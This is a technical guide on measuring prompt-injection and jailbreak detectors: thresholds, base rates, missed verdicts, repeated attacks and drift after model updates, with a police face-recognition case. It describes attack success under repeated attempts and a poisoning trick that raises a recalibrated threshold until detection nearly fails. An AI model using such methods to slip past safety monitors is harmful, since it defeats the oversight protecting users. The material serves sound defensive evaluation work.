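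Whether to count a referral as a flag depends on what happens to the request while it waits for review. If the product holds the request until a person decides, counting the referral makes sense, although the attack is stopped only if the reviewer decides correctly. If the request goes ahead and someone reviews it the next day, the attack has already reached the model, so only blocks should count. The scorecard should state which of these the product does.

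### Labels that mean "it depends"

Some detectors have a middle label instead of a review queue. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen Team, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Controversial text counts as unsafe in "strict" mode and as safe in "loose" mode.

The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest model on seven English prompt benchmarks, against 87.0 for its closest competitor, PolyGuard. That average uses whichever mode, strict or loose, scored better on each benchmark, as the team states under the table. With one mode used throughout, the published scores average about 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), both below PolyGuard. The better mode varied because the benchmarks have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. On ToxicChat, loose mode scored 82.8 and strict mode 68.9, while on the Aegis benchmark,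 strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0.

The team should fix the mode before the test and use it for every class, because a customer can't switch modes according to which benchmark an incoming message resembles. Waibl and colleagues did this, running Qwen3Guard in strict mode and labeling it "strict" in their results. There is also some sense in showing what each mode can do, since a customer can choose the one that suits its own policy.

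### Attacks that fail for other reasons

A failed attack may not be a detection, particularly if the test covers a whole product and not just the detector, because many models refuse harmful requests without any help. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's own by searching for the fixed message that the guardrail returns when it blocks something. Depending on the test setting, the guardrail was responsible for none of the refusals, for 41–45% of them, or for 99%. A buyer who planned to put the same guardrail in front of a more permissive model would need to know this share.

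An attack on an agent can also fail because the agent does nothing. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested a defence that wraps a warning around the user's task. On one model, Mistral Nemo, the defence stopped 110 attacks that had succeeded without it. In 76 of those cases, the agent never called a tool and only wrote out a plan. The benchmark counted each as a successful defence, although an agent that doesn't act is of little use to its owner.

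The simplest way to score a detector is to log its own verdict on each input and compute recall from those verdicts. The share of attacks that succeed against the whole product is also worth reporting as a separate figure.

### Inputs that get no verdict

A detector may time out, return text that the test program can't read, or refuse to discuss the input. The test program needs a rule for these cases, because a careless default can turn a broken test into a perfect score. In four runs by Bounite and Iklassov, the model server rejected all 400 requests because of how the test program had formatted them. The benchmark had only two possible results, attack succeeded and attack failed, so it reported an attack success rate of 0% even though no attack had reached a model.

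Partial failures are harder to notice. Another defence, which puts markers around the user's task, caused the server to reject 64 to 71 of the 400 requests to Mistral Nemo. The benchmark reported attack success of 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, which suggests the defence had almost no effect. But on the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attack success was higher with the defence (35.6%) than without it (30.3%). Bounite and Iklassov propose a third verdict, "inconclusive", and want evaluators to report the share of inconclusive cases next to every rate.

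Published evaluations handle such cases in different ways:

- *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests agents on risky biology tasks, counts a run that produced nothing as "not blocked" when it computes refusal rates, but leaves refused and failed runs out of its pass rate.
- *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, keeps refused runs in its main hacking benchmark as failures and reports the refusal rate separately.
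- *GMP* (2026), a content-moderation benchmark, dropped some models from its main analysis because they refused so often. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, gave no usable answer on over 90% of the examples.

Waibl and colleagues exclude written refusals, cut-off answers and errors from both recall and the false-positive rate, and report how many there were. In their test of harmful requests, gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on 19.7% of inputs. They call a detector unusable if it declines a fifth of its traffic, however accurate it is on the rest.

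Excluding these inputs can also distort the rates, because the missing verdicts aren't spread evenly between attacks and harmless inputs. In the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, gpt-oss-20b answered 4,827 prompts with a written refusal, and only 86 of those prompts were harmless. A product that treated refusals as flags would have stopped thousands of attacks that the published recall leaves out. When Waibl and colleagues counted refusals this way, the larger gpt-oss-120b's lead in jailbreak detection shrank from 18.5 percentage points to 11.1.

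Evaluators also have to decide how to count blocks by a model's provider. When a company uses Claude as a detector, Anthropic's safety classifier sometimes stops the reply before Claude gives a verdict. Waibl and colleagues count such a stop as a flag because it is a judgement about the content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a false-positive rate of 14.4% in the jailbreak tests when these stops counted as flags, and 3.5% when the stopped prompts were left out.

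The most useful rule is to count a missing verdict according to how the product will treat the input. A product "fails open" if it lets an input through when the detector doesn't answer, and "fails closed" if it blocks the input. Suppose that, on tool outputs, detector A timed out on 20 of the 50 injections it failed to flag and on 40 of the 752 harmless outputs it didn't flag.

| Treatment of timeouts | Recall on indirect injection | FPR on tool outputs |
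|---|---|---|
| Let through (fail open) | 150 / 200 = 75% | 48 / 800 = 6% |
| Left out of the count | 150 / 180 = 83% | 48 / 760 = 6.3% |
| Blocked (fail closed) | 170 / 200 = 85% | 88 / 800 = 11% |

The published figures of 75% and 6% are right for a product that fails open. The middle row, which looks the best overall, doesn't describe any real product, because a product has to either pass or block each input.

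Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* advises against excluding patients whose scans were unclear. It recommends a table of positive, indeterminate and negative results for patients with and without the disease, which is the same form as CASCADE's table of outcomes. It also recommends a cautious "intention to diagnose" rule, which counts an unclear result as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. Under this rule, detector A would have 75% recall and an 11% false-positive rate. No single product could do that badly on both measures, but the rule is reasonable when the tester doesn't know how buyers will handle timeouts. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applied the rule to ChatGPT's inconclusive answers about ovarian masses and also reported results without those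 answers.

However, review verdicts and timeouts should be reported in separate rows. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a proposal to keep valid but inconclusive results in the main table and put invalid and missing ones in a separate table. A review verdict is a valid result, because the detector worked but its output was inconclusive. A timeout is a fault, which an engineer may be able to fix without changing how the detector classifies inputs.

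A written standard does not guarantee that people will report any of this. Under the medical reporting standard STARD, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that fewer than 20% of 114 radiology studies had done so.

### Messages, tool outputs, tasks and sessions

A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as outputs or tasks. Detector A flags 6% of harmless tool outputs, but its users care whether their tasks get finished. An agent may read many outputs in one task, and if the product stops the task whenever the detector flags something, each harmless output is another chance to stop it by mistake.

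Let *f* be the false-positive rate per output and *k* the number of outputs in a task. The chance that one harmless output passes is 1 − *f*. If the outputs are independent, the chance that all *k* pass is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance that the detector blocks a harmless task is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* = 6% and *k* = 10, this is 1 − 0.94^10, or 46%. The same formula applies to messages in a chat session:

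| FPR per input | 1 input | 10 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (detector A on ordinary chat) | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 6% (detector A on tool outputs) | 6% | 46% | 95% |

A false-positive rate of 1% per input would interrupt more than a third of tasks with 50 inputs. To wrongly block fewer than 5% of tasks with ten outputs each, a team would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per output.

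Liu measured both units, so readers can check the formula. The AgentDojo tasks had about 3.5 harmless outputs each, and the τ-bench tasks about 2.3.

| Detector and benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, by the formula | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1, AgentDojo | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
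| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |

The formula closely estimates the share of tasks blocked by the two ProtectAI detectors on AgentDojo, but its estimates are too high in the other three rows. One likely reason is that false alarms cluster. A detector that flags one bank record because of its format will probably flag the next one too, so several false alarms fall on a task that was already blocked. The formula also uses the average task length, which overstates the share blocked because tasks vary in length. ProtectAI v2, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 1 have nearly the same false-positive rate per output on AgentDojo, yet the share of tasks they block ranges from 54% to 69%. The formula is therefore useful as a warning, but a team that has whole tasks to replay should measure the task-level rate directly.

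Changing the unit also affects recall. Suppose an agent reads ten outputs and one contains an injection. Detector A has a 75% chance of flagging that output. If the test counts the task as a detection when the detector flags anything in it, the chance rises to about 86%, because a false alarm on any of the nine harmless outputs would also count. Some of those accidental detections would come too late, after the agent had read the injection. A scorecard that gives recall per task should count only flags on the injected output itself, and either use the same unit for the false-positive rate or label the two units.

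### Attacks that get several tries

Attackers can benefit from repetition in the same way. If each attempt has probability *m* of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*. Detector A misses 25% of indirect injections, so an attacker who plants four different ones has a 68% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who plants ten has a 94% chance.

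Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for attacks on that older model with its safeguards. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, while at least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in 100. If attempts were independent, these last two rates would be 38%, which is fairly close to the result, and 99%, which is much too high. A plausible explanation is that some targets resist however often the attacker tries. If half of the targets always resisted and each attack on the other half had a 9.4% chance of success, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, but even 100 attempts would succeed against only about half of the targets.

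An attacker's success rate can depend as much on the number of attempts as on the safeguards. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

These figures measure attacks that succeeded against a model, not attacks that a detector missed, but the same reporting rule applies to both. The scorecard should state recall per attempt. If it also gives a result for repeated attempts, it should state how many there were and whether the attacker changed the text between them, because resending identical text to a detector that always gives the same answer can't change the result. What the product does after a flag also matters. If it closes the account at the first flag, an attacker who is caught needs a new account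 to try again, whereas someone who plants injections on public web pages can leave as many as they like.

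## Setting and stating the threshold

Every recall and false-positive rate on a scorecard is measured at a particular threshold, and moving the threshold changes both. An operating point is the threshold in use, together with the recall and false-positive rate it produces. The right operating point depends largely on how rare attacks are in the traffic the detector will screen.

### Base rates and precision

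The base rate is the share of real traffic that consists of attacks. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. Out of *N* inputs, *bN* are attacks, and the detector flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* inputs are harmless, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the flagged attacks by all flagged inputs cancels *N* and gives

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

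Suppose detector A screens a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 92 of the attacks, but it also flags 2% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which produces 19,998 false alarms. Only 92 of the 20,090 alerts are real, a precision of 0.46%. On the test set, where 23% of the inputs were attacks, its precision was 93.2%.

Now suppose that a higher threshold would give detector A 80% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

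| Per day, with 100 attacks in a million inputs | 92% recall, 2% FPR | 80% recall, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 92 | 80 |
| Attacks missed | 8 | 20 |
| False alarms | about 20,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.46% | 7.4% |
| Alerts per attack caught | 218 | 13.5 |

The higher threshold misses 12 more attacks a day and avoids about 19,000 false alarms. If people read the alerts, the higher threshold is probably better, since few teams could read 20,000 alerts a day carefully. If the alerts go to a second, slower detector, the lower threshold may be better. A second detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would cut the 20,090 alerts to about 83 attacks and 200 false alarms. This optimistically assumes that the two detectors' mistakes are independent.

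*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that watches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 0.002%. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He also thought that staff would soon ignore a system whose alarms were wrong half the time. His evidence came from operators of power stations and other plants, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

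The formula shows why recall has little effect on precision. When attacks are rare, *f*(1 − *b*) is usually much larger than *rb*, so precision is roughly *rb*/*f*. Perfect recall would raise detector A's precision only from 0.46% to 0.50%, while halving its false-positive rate would double precision to 0.91%. Half of the alerts would be real only if the false-positive rate were about 0.009%, or one harmless input in 11,000. Detector A's test had 5,000 harmless inputs, too few to confirm a rate that low.

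Teams rarely know their base rate. They can have people label a random sample of traffic, but if one input in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one. A scorecard can deal with this by giving precision at several base rates and letting readers pick the closest:

| Base rate | Precision at 92% recall, 2% FPR | Precision at 80% recall, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 89% |
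| 1 in 1,000 | 4.4% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 7.4% |

These figures hold only if real harmless traffic has the same mix of chat, tool outputs and security questions as the test, since a different mix would change the 2%.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

False alarms make up nearly all of the alerts, so a team can set its threshold from the number of alerts it can review. If it can review 1,000 alerts a day out of a million inputs, it needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. It should then compare detectors by their recall at that rate. Excellent recall at a 5% false-positive rate doesn't help this team if the detector's recall drops sharply at 0.1%.

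The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates. It equals the average of recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so rates below 1% get one hundredth of the weight. If two detectors had identical curves above 1%, but below it one caught every attack and the other caught none, their AUCs would differ by only 0.01.

OpenAI's injection check had an AUC of 0.943 but zero recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Other figures in the company's October 2025 documentation suggest how this can happen. The test had 500 attacks and 500 harmless conversations, and precision was 98.2% at 80% recall. That implies seven or eight false alarms, or a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Recall therefore jumps from zero to about 80% as the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

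A likely reason is that the underlying model, gpt-4.1-nano, outputs its confidence as a number and gives the same top score to most of the attacks and a few harmless conversations. No threshold can separate inputs with equal scores, so the check flags all of them or none. Raising recall further also raises the false-positive rate, to about 17% at 90% recall and 42% at 95%, based on the published precision figures.

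So the zero is correct, but a team that could tolerate a false-positive rate of 1.5% would get a very different detector from one that had to stay under 1%. A scorecard that gives recall at two or three false-positive rates, and marks the one in use, would show such a jump. It should also leave out precision measured on a test in which half the inputs are attacks. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the 98.2% precision would fall to about 0.5%.

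Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, similarly distinguish ranking prompts by risk from deciding which to block under a limit on false alarms. They compared several types of detector on several test sets, and no type was best on all of them. Adding features that detect structural signs of an attack, such as text that imitates a system prompt, brought modest gains, including better results at low false-positive rates on some of the harder sets. A buyer comparing AUCs could easily miss an improvement at low false-positive rates.

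AUC is still useful during development, before anyone has chosen a threshold, for checking whether a new version better separates attacks from harmless inputs.

### Choosing the threshold and freezing it

A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a target false-positive rate from the number of false alarms that the product and its reviewers can bear.
2. Run the detector on harmless inputs that will not appear in the test, and find the lowest threshold at which it flags no more than the target share of them.
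3. Freeze that threshold before anyone scores the test set, and record it with the version of the detector.
4. Use it for every attack class and every benign class.
5. Report the false-positive rate obtained on the test beside the target.

The second step needs many harmless inputs. With 1,000 of them, the ten highest scores determine the threshold for a target of 1%, but a single odd input can determine it for a target of 0.1%.

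The last step matters because the measured rate often differs from the target. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) describe a detector that looks for attacks in a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. They chose thresholds on validation data with more than 15,000 harmless inputs, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, and then froze them. On the test's text inputs, the version built on the model Phi-3.5 had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so a scorecard that gave only the target would have understated this rate by a factor of five. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the test had only about 1,000 harmless inputs, text and images together, and 0.5% of the text inputs is at most five false alarms. Azov and colleagues say that the target guided their choice of threshold and does not guarantee a rate on new data.

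In the same experiments, changing only the threshold had a large effect. When Azov and colleagues moved the detector to a model they had not used to choose its other settings, F1 on images was 0.68 with the old threshold. Choosing a new threshold for that model raised it to 0.98.

#### One threshold or many

Some developers choose a separate threshold for each benchmark, which makes every row of results look better. Detector A's developer could raise the threshold for security questions until only 2% set off an alarm, and lower it for encoded text until recall reached 90%. Each figure would be accurate at its own threshold, but no customer could get both, because the product can't identify in advance whether a message is a security question or an encoded attack.

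*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports headline results for its own detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks at a single threshold, applied to all 12,111 examples from 16 public benchmarks. Among the thresholds that kept the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%, Goehausen and Sousa chose the one with the highest F1. They justify the 1% limit as roughly the point at which users start to ignore or bypass a detector. On a service with a million inputs a day, that limit would still allow about 10,000 false alarms daily.

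Goehausen and Sousa's results also show why F1 is a weak basis for picking a threshold. To check stability, they split the data into five parts and chose a threshold for each by F1, without the 1% limit. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, which they call tight clustering, though the range seems wide. F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, but the false-positive rate may still have varied. Their figures imply that about 73% of the examples are attacks, so tripling a false-positive rate of 1% would lower F1 by less than half a percentage point.

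For comparisons with competitors, Goehausen and Sousa adjust the threshold on each benchmark to match the false-positive rate that the competitor published there. This fairly compares how many attacks the detectors catch at the same false-positive rate, but it gives little indication of how a detector would perform for a customer at one fixed threshold. The method also requires competitors to publish a false-positive rate. Lakera had published none for three sets of attacks, so Goehausen and Sousa assumed 1%.

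Separate thresholds are acceptable when the product can distinguish the types of input. An agent's software can distinguish user text from tool outputs, so detector A could use a higher threshold for tool outputs, where it now flags 6% of harmless inputs. The scorecard should then list both thresholds and show which one was used for each row.

#### Choosing on the test data

Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge another weakness in the matched comparisons. They picked each threshold on the same examples that they then scored, so the results are slightly better than a threshold fixed in advance would have produced. How they chose the headline threshold is less clear. They say in one place that they searched for it on the predictions that make up the results, and in another that they chose it on separate validation data. With one threshold and 12,000 examples, the difference is probably small, but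 readers need to know which data they used.

The problem grows as the test set shrinks. Suppose a team has 200 harmless inputs and sets the threshold so that the detector flags exactly two. The scorecard will report a false-positive rate of 1.0%, which matches the target because the team chose the threshold to produce that rate. On new inputs of the same kind, the rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.8%. A separate test set could show the team that it had missed the target. The reported results become more optimistic if the team tries several versions of the detector on the same 200 inputs and keeps the one with the best recall, since it will partly be selecting for luck.

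### One threshold, unequal error rates

A single threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups of inputs, as detector A's 0.2%, 6% and 22% show. British police have a face-search system with the same problem across groups of people. Like an AI security detector, it produces scores, one for each comparison, and someone has to set a threshold.

Police submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. It returns the photographs that score above the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory tested this software for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, using pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The volunteer's photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.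 Recall here is the share of the first set of searches that returned the right person, and the false-positive identification rate is the share of the second set that returned anyone.

| Threshold | Recall, everyone | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
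| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate of 2.7% describes none of the three groups well. When the groups are also split by sex, the rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The ratios between groups are unreliable because the white rate is so low that its standard error is as large as the rate itself, as it would be with a single false match. But the difference between 0.04% and 5.5% is far too large to be chance.

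Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives for every group in this test but made recall unequal, at 97.9% for Asian subjects, 91.3% for white subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. A scorecard that listed only false positives at 0.90 would have shown no difference between the groups.

#### The dispute over the police setting

The threshold the police use is not public. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased, and their national council ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to internal documents, the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The Home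 Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that, at the setting used by police, the software returns a match in over 99% of searches when the person is in the database. It says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's test, recall reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false-positive rates were very unequal. The Home Office's figure appears to come from that test, and if so, the police setting was probably in that range.

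The ministry defends the searches by saying that the results are only leads. A trained operator and then an investigator look at every possible match, and they must seek other evidence before acting. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

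The drop from 56% to 14% cannot settle the argument, because both figures include correct and incorrect matches. If most of the lost matches were wrong, the police lost little. But the higher threshold may have removed many useful leads, because the laboratory's pictures were generally of good quality and a correct match from a blurred security camera may score much lower. The police would need to count confirmed matches at each threshold to tell which happened.

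The false-positive rates measured in the laboratory may also be lower than those in real use. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, and adding photographs at a fixed threshold can increase the number of false matches but never reduce it.

Two later developments bear on the ministry's defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that a police inspectorate examined the searches and found that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match. The inspectorate also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. We therefore can't assume that human review will correct the false matches the threshold lets through. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals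 Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the software's maker, Cognitec, says that the police were using an old version and that upgrades have since greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that, it says, "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". Outsiders can make little use of that assurance unless the ministry also publishes the setting in use.

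The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the data-protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the ministry and the police. A scorecard showing the threshold in force and each group's error rates at that threshold would have given the regulator, a year earlier, the information it needed.

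### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold that was right when it was tested can become wrong when the software around it changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies this problem in probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to flag harmful prompts. A probe needs little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. But when the company replaces the model with a newer version, the probe receives different numbers for the same prompt.

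Shire and Kim set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, updated the model, and measured the same probe at the same threshold again. They ran 18 such tests on 16 updates of public models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by at least half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. These two updates of the model Mistral 7B had the largest effects in each direction:

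| | Base version to chat version | Chat version 0.1 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | rose from 1.01% to 15.12% | fell by about 95% |
| Recall | rose from 39.6% to 79.1% | fell from 73.8% to 36.5% |
| AUC | 0.917 to 0.911 | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The first update would have flooded the product with false alarms, which users would notice. The second is more dangerous because the detector raised fewer alarms while missing almost two thirds of harmful prompts. AUC barely changed in either case. Shire and Kim also applied an existing set of rules for spotting outdated probes by their AUC, which raised no warning in any of the 18 tests.

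A simple model shows how the error rates can move so far while AUC stays still. Suppose that scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that scores for attacks follow the same curve with a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate. Now let an update shift every score by the same amount:

| Shift in all scores | False-positive rate | Recall | AUC |
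|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

AUC depends only on whether attacks score higher than harmless prompts, so shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change it. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. When Shire and Kim allowed for changes in both the mean and the spread of the harmless scores, they accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases from the second phase of their study.

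It is less certain how often this would happen in practice. In eight of the first nine tests, the update turned a base model into a chat model, and few companies would make a change that large without retesting. The rate moved by a factor of two or more in two of four updates from one chat version to the next. One of those two also changed the text that the model receives before each prompt, so the new weights may not be the only cause. All the models were small and had open weights. The type of training also seems to matter. When Shire and Kim trained a model further on safety data, the threshold's error rates moved much more than when they trained it on general instructions, so an update meant to make a model safer may be especially likely to change its detector's error rates.

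A detector that is a separate model and reads only text does not have this problem when the product's main model changes. It can still drift if its developer updates it. A general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge can also drift if its provider replaces the version behind the same name.

The team can fix this with little work if it keeps the harmless prompts that it used to set the threshold. It runs them through the updated system and counts how many are flagged. In the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, across many layers of the models, this check detected about 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and it gave a false warning in about 11% of the others. The AUC rule detected 2% of the same cases. If the rate has moved, the team can set a new threshold on the same prompts. This brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of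 its target (between 0.98% and 1.02%) in all nine of Shire and Kim's tests of this method.

Resetting the threshold does not restore recall, however. Recall fell from 39.6% before the Mistral update that caused the surge in false alarms to 35.1% after it, at the corrected threshold. The team therefore also needs to rerun its labelled attacks and replace both figures on the scorecard.

The stored prompts used to set the threshold also need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim slipped ten harmful prompts with very high scores into a set of 1,000. With a 1% target, those ten used up the whole false-positive allowance, so the new threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt and the detector caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Setting the threshold on live traffic carries a similar risk even without tampering. In one version of that method, recall fell to between 20% and 32%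 when the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5% around the time of the update, because the method counted the extra attacks as part of the normal range of scores.

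## Showing how uncertain each number is

Once the threshold is frozen, the team can run the test and compute a rate for every class. Each rate depends partly on which examples the test happened to include. Detector A caught 20 of 50 encoded attacks, but it might have caught 16 or 25 of another 50 written in the same way. A scorecard can show how large this variation is by printing a 95% interval beside each rate.

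### What a 95% interval means

If a team repeated its test many times, each time with fresh examples of the same kind, and computed a 95% interval from each test, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate, which is the rate the detector would have on an endless supply of such examples. Strictly, only a Bayesian interval, which is computed by a different method, can be read as a range with a 95% chance of containing the true rate. People often read the first kind of interval that way too, and for a single proportion the two methods usually give similar ranges.

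The interval estimates how well the detector would do on attacks like the ones in the test. If detector A always gives the same verdict on the same text, its 40% recall on these 50 encoded attacks is exact. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the rate on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and the rate on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because it has to allow for the choice of questions. Buyers care about attacks that nobody has tested yet, so a scorecard should give the interval for generalized accuracy and label it that way. ExecutiveGov reports that another NIST document, still a draft, recommends intervals or standard errors for all benchmark scores.

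### Computing the interval

The textbook formula for a 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of examples. It fails near 0% and 100%, where good detectors' results tend to be. One false alarm in 50 harmless inputs gives a range from −1.9% to 5.9%, and no false alarms gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly.

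Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often this formula goes wrong by simulating tens of thousands of small tests in which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which performed well even on small tests:

The 95% Wilson score interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* examples is ( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

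For detector A's encoded attacks, *p* is 0.40 and *n* is 50. The first two terms add up to 0.438, the term after the ± sign is 0.141, and the divisor is 1.077. The interval therefore runs from 0.297/1.077 to 0.579/1.077, or 28% to 54%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook formula for confidence intervals, but most of its examples have thousands of questions, and at that size the choice between the textbook formula and the Wilson interval hardly matters. Scorecard rows often have 50 or 200 examples, so the Wilson interval is the safer default for them. Common statistics software computes it in one line.

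| Class | Flagged | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 970 of 1,000 | 97% | 95.7–97.9% |
| Indirect injection in tool outputs | 150 of 200 | 75% | 69–80% |
| Encoded text | 20 of 50 | 40% | 28–54% |
| Data exfiltration | 240 of 250 | 96% | 92.8–97.8% |
| *All attacks* | *1,380 of 1,500* | *92%* | *90.5–93.3%* |
| Ordinary chat | 8 of 4,000 | 0.2% | 0.10–0.39% |
| Tool outputs | 48 of 800 | 6% | 4.6–7.9% |
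| Security-related questions | 44 of 200 | 22% | 17–28% |
| *All harmless inputs* | *100 of 5,000* | *2%* | *1.6–2.4%* |

The interval for all attacks is narrow, but it applies only to traffic with the same mix of attack classes as the test.

The upper end of the interval for ordinary chat is almost four times the lower end, even though that row looks the most certain. On a service with a million chat messages a day, that range runs from about 1,000 false alarms a day to 3,900. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate also makes precision uncertain. At the higher threshold considered earlier, with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, detector A's precision was 7.4% when one input in 10,000 was an attack. If the 0.1% came from five false alarms in 5,000 harmless inputs, its interval is 0.04% to 0.23%, and precision could be anywhere from 3% to 16%.

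F1 isn't a simple proportion, so it needs a different method. Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model to generate thousands of plausible sets of error rates from the four counts, compute F1 for each set, and report the middle 95% of the results.

### When to use the exact interval

The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average, but it drops below that for some true rates. The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, has at least 95% coverage for every true rate. Its lower end is the true rate at which the detector would have had a 2.5% chance of flagging at least as many inputs as it did. Its upper end is the true rate at which the detector would have had a 2.5% chance of flagging no more inputs than it did. If the detector flagged 20 of 50 inputs, the exact interval is 26% to 55%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide for general use,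 and they are probably right for an ordinary scorecard row.

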